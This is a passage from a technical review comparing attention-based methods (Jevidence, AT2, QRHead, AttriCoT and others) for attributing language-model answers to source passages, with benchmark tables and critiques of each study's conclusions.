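*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up to AT2, uses System One models, which are language models adapted to choose from a fixed list of answers in one pass without writing any text. Unlike AT2, it aims to find the passages relevant to the question, whether or not they influenced the model's choice.

Their method, Jevidence, also learns one coefficient per head from the effects of removing text, but it differs from AT2 in two main ways. First, it removes one unit of text at a time, such as a sentence or a table row, and trains the scores to correlate with the resulting drops in probability. Second, it uses attention from several positions near the end of the prompt, not just the last one, with a second coefficient per head for the average over the earlier positions. The second change accounts for the largest part of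 its improvement over AT2. When AT2 scores a written sentence, it averages over several tokens, but a System One model chooses its answer at a single position, so without this change there is no such averaging.

Cheng and colleagues trained the coefficients on 44,747 questions about short documents and tested them on 3,279 questions from seven datasets in which people had marked the relevant evidence. The test documents were longer, averaging about 37 units instead of 8. On models from Google's Gemma family, Jevidence found the marked evidence more often than AT2, ContextCite and seven other methods. It added 2 to 7% to the time needed for an answer, while ContextCite with 128 ablations took 68 to 88 times as long as Jevidence.

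Jevidence learned from measurements made by removing one unit at a time, but in 20 of 24 models its top-ranked unit matched the marked evidence more often than the unit those measurements ranked first. The two methods were about equal on questions where removing one unit could change the prediction substantially. Jevidence was better when the document repeated the evidence or when the model could answer without it. In those cases removing one unit has little effect, but the learned coefficients still give high scores to the relevant sentence.

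This helps in finding evidence, but it also means that the ranking may not show what the model relied on, because a model that answers from memory doesn't need the sentence that Jevidence ranks first. When the model answered incorrectly, Jevidence still found evidence for the correct answer more often than removals did. Its rankings also barely changed when Cheng and colleagues replaced a correct figure in a financial question with a wrong one or with the letter x. The model may have read the right passage and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case the score would be faithful as well as relevant. Or the heads may respond to whatever resembles the question, regardless of how the model reaches its decision. Agreement with human annotations can't distinguish these explanations.

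## Where selected heads succeed and where they fail

QRHead selects a short list of heads and AT2 learns a coefficient for every head, but both then use the same heads or coefficients for every input. This works only if the heads that pointed to the right text in the training examples also do so on new inputs. In a new input, the answer may be "yes" instead of a name, the document may be ten times longer, or the model may write a page of reasoning before answering.

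### When the answer appears in the evidence

Buchmann and Gurevych compared equal weights, QRHead and AT2 on three Llama models (1, 8 and 70 billion parameters) and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 8 and 32 billion). In their main tests, each prompt contained about 20 documents, and each method had to find the ones a reader would need to verify the model's answer. To separate bad citations from bad answers, they scored only questions that the model had answered correctly. The score is the percentage of the needed documents that appeared among a method's top picks, and each method got one more pick than there were needed documents.

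The relationship between answer and evidence differs across four of the datasets. In RepliQA, the answer is a phrase from one document. In BoolQ-M, one document answers a yes-or-no question. MuSiQue questions require a chain of two to four documents. NeoQA questions require two invented news articles, either as a chain or to work out the time between two events. The other two datasets have long source texts. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers, and GovReport contains summaries of government reports. Annotations in these two datasets are incomplete, so a trained checking model judged whether the top two passages supported each statement.

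The table shows results averaged over the six models. BM25 matches words, while Dragon is a search model that compares meanings. For both, the query was the question together with the correct answer.

| Method | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | QASPER | GovReport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads equally | 99.7 | 53.0 | 55.6 | 44.1 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
| QRHead | 99.9 | 78.3 | 68.2 | 58.3 | 64.1 | 67.8 |
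| AT2 | 99.9 | 88.5 | 68.9 | 50.5 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
| The model's own citations | 88.7 | 89.8 | 50.4 | 57.8 | 46.9 | 37.5 |
| BM25 | 98.7 | 70.1 | 49.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| Dragon | 99.6 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 69.4 | 57.3 | 62.3 |

On RepliQA, even equal weights are nearly perfect. On the other five datasets, QRHead beat equal weights in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, and AT2 did so in 27. The comparison somewhat favors the selected heads, because on the first four datasets QRHead and AT2 had learned from examples of the same dataset, while equal weights involve no learning. Buchmann and Gurevych also left out the calibration normally used with equal weights.

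The models differed widely in how well they cited documents themselves, which the averages don't show. The smallest Llama model could hardly cite at all, while Qwen3-32B cited 76.1% of the needed documents on MuSiQue and 81.4% on NeoQA. The better of QRHead and AT2 found only 70.5% and 65.9% in the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the better attention method found more of the needed documents (72.7% and 78.2%) than the model cited (54.3% and 61.6%).

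Attention methods have difficulty with chains of documents because the answer usually appears only in the last one. Suppose a question asks when the architect of a town's library died, and the model answers "1962". The attention from "1962" can easily lead to the document that gives the year of death, but nothing in "1962" connects it to the document that names the architect. In MuSiQue, the last document contains 97% of the answer's words on average, while the earlier ones contain 7 to 12%, about the same as irrelevant documents, so the attention methods found fewer of the earlier documents.

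Buchmann and Gurevych attribute the search models' advantage to the use of the question, since the attention methods in this test used only attention from the answer. This explanation fits BoolQ-M, where the right document contains 72% of the question's words and the others 27%. It fits MuSiQue less well, because irrelevant documents share as many words with the question as the needed ones. A model that compares meanings may still benefit from the question, though. QRHead originally used attention from the question, so adding it back is an obvious next test.

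Attention weights can identify the right document even when the answer is a single word. In Llama-3.1-8B, both QRHead and AT2 found the right document for 99.9% of the yes-or-no questions. In Qwen3-8B, AT2 found it for 94.4% and QRHead for only 44.1%. Both methods read the same attention weights, so the information was available in Qwen3-8B too, but QRHead often missed it with the 16 heads it had selected from 150 examples.

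The methods also make different mistakes. In the larger Qwen3 models, attention helped most with the document that contains the answer, and Dragon helped most with the earlier steps. Qwen3-32B's own citations averaged 89.3 on the first four datasets, and a weighted sum of all six scores raised this to 93.8. On QASPER and GovReport, combining methods brought no consistent gain over the best single one.

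### Citations from a single head

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous manuscript, selects only one head. To find it, the method has the model answer 200 questions about long documents, then uses sentence embeddings to match each clause of an answer with the source sentence closest in meaning. A head gains points if its most attended token lies in the matched sentence while the model writes the clause. Unlike QRHead, the method also deducts points if a head's attention stays on one sentence while the model writes a clause that matches no source sentence.

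The method can also cite nothing. It adds up the head's attention on each source sentence and rescales the totals into shares that sum to 1. Its score is the largest share minus the normalized entropy of the shares (their entropy divided by its maximum possible value). If the score is above −0.7, the method cites every sentence whose share is more than half of the largest share; otherwise it cites nothing. Suppose there are 100 source sentences. If two of them have shares of 0.5 and 0.3 and the rest divide the remaining 0.2 evenly, the score is 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08, and the method cites those two. If one sentence has a share of 0.05 and the others divide the remaining 0.95 evenly, the score is 0.05 − 0.99 = −0.94, and the method cites nothing.

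On LongBench-Cite, a set of tasks with long English and Chinese documents, GPT-4o judged whether each citation supported its statement. The single head reached an F1 score of 82.7 to 86.4 in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For one of them, LongCite-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned to write citations, the written citations scored 72.0 and the best head scored 86.4. Using more heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the score slightly, from 82.7 with one to 81.2 with ten. All four models did worst on HotpotQA (67.9 to 78.7), whose questions, like MuSiQue's, require combining several documents.

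These results need some caution. The subtitle describes the attribution as faithful, but the evaluation measures only support, and the baselines don't include average attention, QRHead or AT2. The limitations section describes an unrelated project on merging fine-tuned models, so nobody seems to have checked the manuscript carefully.

### From one output token to the next

QRHead and AT2 score a head by its average behavior over many examples. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked at individual output tokens instead. They hid a random identifier in a long text and asked the model to repeat it. Using Wu and colleagues' criterion, they counted a head as active at a generation step if it copied that step's token from the hidden identifier.

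In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were active at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at some point. Lin and colleagues compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads that copy most often. They measured overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.35 between the active heads and the fixed list, and 0.28 between the active heads at one step and those at the next.

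The overlap with the fixed list looks low partly because the sets differ in size. The overlap between 13 heads and a list of 20 can't exceed 13/20, or 0.65, and a value of 0.35 means that roughly 8 or 9 of the 13 were on the list. With a list of 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.12, but the highest possible value was 0.13, so the list must contain nearly all of the active heads. The same calculation shows that the list contains about 90% or more of the active heads in each of the other four models. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' conclusion that even a longer list misses most of them. The active heads do change from token to token, but mostly within a fixed group of about 100.

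To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran each step twice, first to find the active heads and then with those heads masked. Llama-3.1-8B then failed at almost every text length and needle position. Masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list, or at random, caused only some failures. In another test, with 5,000 tokens of text, they masked a growing number of active heads. Between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed list became active in response, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 0 by the time they had masked 20. Masking active heads also did the most harm on HotpotQA, where they counted a head as active if it gave a large share of its attention to the supporting facts.

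The needle experiment shows that the model depends on these heads, but the comparison with a fixed list is a little unfair because the experiment removes exactly the heads attending to the right token at that moment, while a fixed list always includes some idle ones. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong character in the identifier counts as a failure.

Choosing heads at each step is possible in practice because a small network can predict the active heads from the model's final hidden vector (with an F1 score of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B). Lin and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA. The model wrote its answer with the context hidden. Whenever it seemed uncertain, a few heads determined which pieces of the context it could see, and it rewrote the sentence. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B, which got 25.2% without any context.

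| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads | 10 heads | 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted at each step | 45.6 | 28.6 | 29.2 |
| Fixed list | 39.8 | 28.0 | 28.2 |
| Random, new at each step | 27.2 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| Random, fixed | 27.2 | 27.6 | 27.6 |

Choosing five heads at each step scored 5.8 points higher than using a fixed list. In three other models the gain was at most 1.6 points, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed list was better by 4.4. With 10 or 20 heads, no selection method did much better than picking heads at random. Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise from heads that aren't needed at that step. But in the tests of QRHead, 16 selected heads of the same model did far better than 16 random ones, so the drop with more heads may have more to do with how this experiment turns attention into visible text. So far, there is good evidence that the active heads change between steps,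 but little that choosing heads at each step is worth the effort.

Averaging over a whole answer can still hide a useful head. If a head attends to the right sentence during only one of 20 output tokens, averaging reduces its weight on that sentence to a twentieth. Ding and colleagues avoid this by scoring single phrases.

### Other tasks and other training examples

AT2's coefficients transferred well from general instructions to the ordinary questions and summaries that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues suspect that the important heads depend on the task. They base this on AT2's weaker results in tracing attacks, but say that dispersed attention could also explain those results.

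Buchmann and Gurevych provide further evidence that selected heads transfer between tasks. They used heads and coefficients from MuSiQue for the scientific papers, and from RepliQA for the government reports. Answers in RepliQA average five words, while the reports call for a summary of up to 15 sentences, yet QRHead and AT2 still beat equal weights by 10 points or more on the reports. The researchers chose these training sets after preliminary experiments, so other sets might have transferred less well. The same heads seem to be useful across ordinary reading tasks, but it is unclear whether they are also useful for texts written to mislead the model.

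In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. For example, the German word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to. They modified a head so that 99% of its attention from the ambiguous word went to a relevant word, then measured how often the model preferred the correct translation. They tested four models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on four target languages. Testing every head would have taken thousands of runs per model, so they ranked the heads by gradients and tested mainly the top 3%.

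A head's average attention to the relevant word did not predict its effect on accuracy. In EuroLLM-1.7B, one head in layer 14 attends strongly from the translated pronoun to the original one. Maka and colleagues set its attention to eleven values from 1% to 99%, and accuracy never changed by more than chance could explain. Raising the attention of certain other heads in the same model increased accuracy from 83.1% by up to 3.6 percentage points. Maka and colleagues suspect that the model has several heads for the same job, so it can do without any one of them.

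This finding is less damaging to attribution than it sounds, because a redundant head can still point to the right word. But it counts against using high average attention to identify the heads a model depends on. Only the settings below the head's normal level test whether the model uses the attention it already gives.

How transferable a list of heads appears also depends on whether heads are compared by average attention or by effect on accuracy. When Maka and colleagues compared languages, the gender tests shared many heads by average attention but substantially fewer by effect on accuracy, so comparing heads only by attention could overestimate how much two tasks have in common. For auxiliary verbs, the languages shared many heads by both measures. A few heads helped with several kinds of word and several languages.

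The gradients were also more reliable for choosing heads than they would be for explaining single predictions. As the researchers increased a head's attention, the gradient for an individual sentence sometimes changed sign, while the average over the dataset changed steadily in one direction.

### When the model reasons first

The Qwen3 models in Buchmann and Gurevych's tests write out their reasoning before they answer. When this reasoning stayed in the context, the attention methods found fewer of the right documents, so the results above come from runs with the reasoning masked. A likely cause is that the answer's tokens attend to the reasoning instead of the documents, as they do with agents' summaries.

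Masking the reasoning improves the citations but changes what they explain. The model generated its answer with its reasoning in context, but the attention weights come from a run with the reasoning masked. This difference hardly matters for finding a supporting document, but it matters a lot for finding out what the model relied on, because the reasoning may have determined the answer.

The alternative is to treat the reasoning steps as sources too. When AT2 scored these steps in a small reasoning model, it did about as well as a separate ablation fit. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) traces every step to the steps before it. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence of the question or one reasoning step at a time, recomputes the probability of everything that follows, and fits a linear model to the changes.

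They also tried an attention-based method that needs less computation. It sets the attention weights on a step to zero in a single layer, then passes the result through a shortened network directly to the output. To compare methods, they removed the highest-ranked steps, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured how far the log-probability of each later step fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Higher values are better, and the last two rows show the best variant for each model. "DS" marks models trained on the output of a DeepSeek reasoning model.

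| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Masking one sentence at a time | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model for a ranking | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Changing attention in one layer | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

AttriCoT scored two to three times as high as the attention-based method, but the test removes text, which favors methods that also work by removing text. The attention-based method doesn't use attention weights as scores or select heads, so we can conclude little about QRHead or AT2 from its failure. The result mainly shows that intervening in one layer is a poor substitute for removing a step, perhaps because the step's content still reaches the output through the other layers.

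AttriCoT's scores also suggest why tracing back only one step isn't enough. The question's influence, relative to that of earlier output, was strong in the first steps, then weakened, and grew again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues think the models return to the question to check an answer they have already reached. The final answer can thus depend on the input both directly and through many intermediate steps.

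### Longer contexts

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested attribution methods on texts of up to 10,000 tokens. They hid an invented password in irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They then measured what share of each method's total score fell on the relevant parts, which they defined as the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the question. AT2 was usually the best of the existing methods, but its share fell sharply as the text got longer. The first two rows of the table give their figures for Mistral-7B, and the last row is calculated from them.

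| | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant tokens, share of the text | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Relevant tokens, share of AT2's score | 20.4% | 14.4% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Average score of a relevant token divided by that of an irrelevant one | 3.3 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 8.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the methods become unreliable in long contexts, but the last row shows that the average relevant token stands out more as the text grows. Its share of the total shrinks only because there are so many more irrelevant tokens, as also happens with attention weights. This is a problem when adding up scores over large parts of a text, but it may not matter when looking only for the top-ranked sentence. The ranking could have improved or got worse, because the results don't include rankings and the tokens counted as relevant include the beginning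 and end of the prompt, which usually attract attention anyway.

Their second test is more informative about ranking. They removed the lowest-scoring tokens from long contexts and had the model answer questions that require combining documents. With AT2's scores, Qwen3-14B answered 82.1% of the questions correctly after losing a tenth of the tokens and 81.2% after losing half. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when only a tenth of the tokens remained, and to 36.2% with a twentieth. AT2 can therefore identify a lot of text that the model doesn't need, but some tokens the model does need aren't among the highest-scoring tenth. Part of the drop must also come from removing single tokens, which leaves broken text.

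The method Zhang and colleagues propose doesn't select heads, and it did better, with 65.1% and 51.2%. It adds a number to each token's attention logits, the same in every head and layer, and adjusts these numbers to make the output more probable while keeping them small. The final numbers are the scores. Giving each head and layer its own numbers made the optimization unstable and didn't improve the results. The method is much slower than AT2 because it needs a new optimization for every output. Its scores also measure how much extra attention to a token would help rather than how much the model used the token.

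### Llama, Qwen and larger models

Buchmann and Gurevych report that attention methods work better on Llama than on Qwen, and suggest that differences in architecture or training are the cause. The size of the difference depends on the method and the task. On the first four datasets, QRHead averaged 87.3 with Llama-3.1-8B and 66.6 with Qwen3-8B, while AT2 averaged 82.5 with Llama and 79.9 with Qwen. Nearly all of QRHead's gap comes from BoolQ-M and NeoQA. The two models scored within a point of each other on MuSiQue.

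The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the Qwen models had written reasoning, which the researchers then masked, and each model's score covers only the questions it answered correctly. In *Reading Citations from Attention*, the best head of Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 85.3, slightly higher than the 83.5 of Llama-3.1-8B's best head. Qwen models evidently have heads that point to the evidence, so their users should probably spend more effort on finding them.

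Selection also matters more in larger models. The table averages Buchmann and Gurevych's results over all six datasets.

| | Llama, 1B | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads equally | 58.9 | 77.1 | 66.1 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 45.1 |
| QRHead | 64.1 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 69.7 |

In both families, equal weights did much worse with the largest model than with the 8-billion-parameter one, while QRHead did about as well or slightly better. The gap between the two methods grew from 5 to 17 points in Llama and from 8 to 25 in Qwen3. This may be because larger models have a higher proportion of heads that mostly attend to the first token, as Barbero and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. Each family had only three models, so this is weak evidence of a trend.

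Even the 70-billion-parameter model is probably small by current standards. In the other studies, Maka and colleagues tested models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, Lin and colleagues 3 to 13 billion, Wei and colleagues 8 to 14 billion, and Zhang and colleagues 7 to 24 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their strongest models or give outsiders access to the attention weights, so nobody outside these companies can check whether the same methods work on those models.

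Commercial models may not need selected heads to find supporting documents. Buchmann and Gurevych also tested the written citations of GPT-5.2, a commercial model that OpenAI has since replaced with stronger ones. It cited 87.0% of the needed documents on MuSiQue and 93.8% on NeoQA. The best results for QRHead or AT2 in any of the six open models were 73.2% and 78.2%, respectively. However, a written citation doesn't show which documents influenced the answer.
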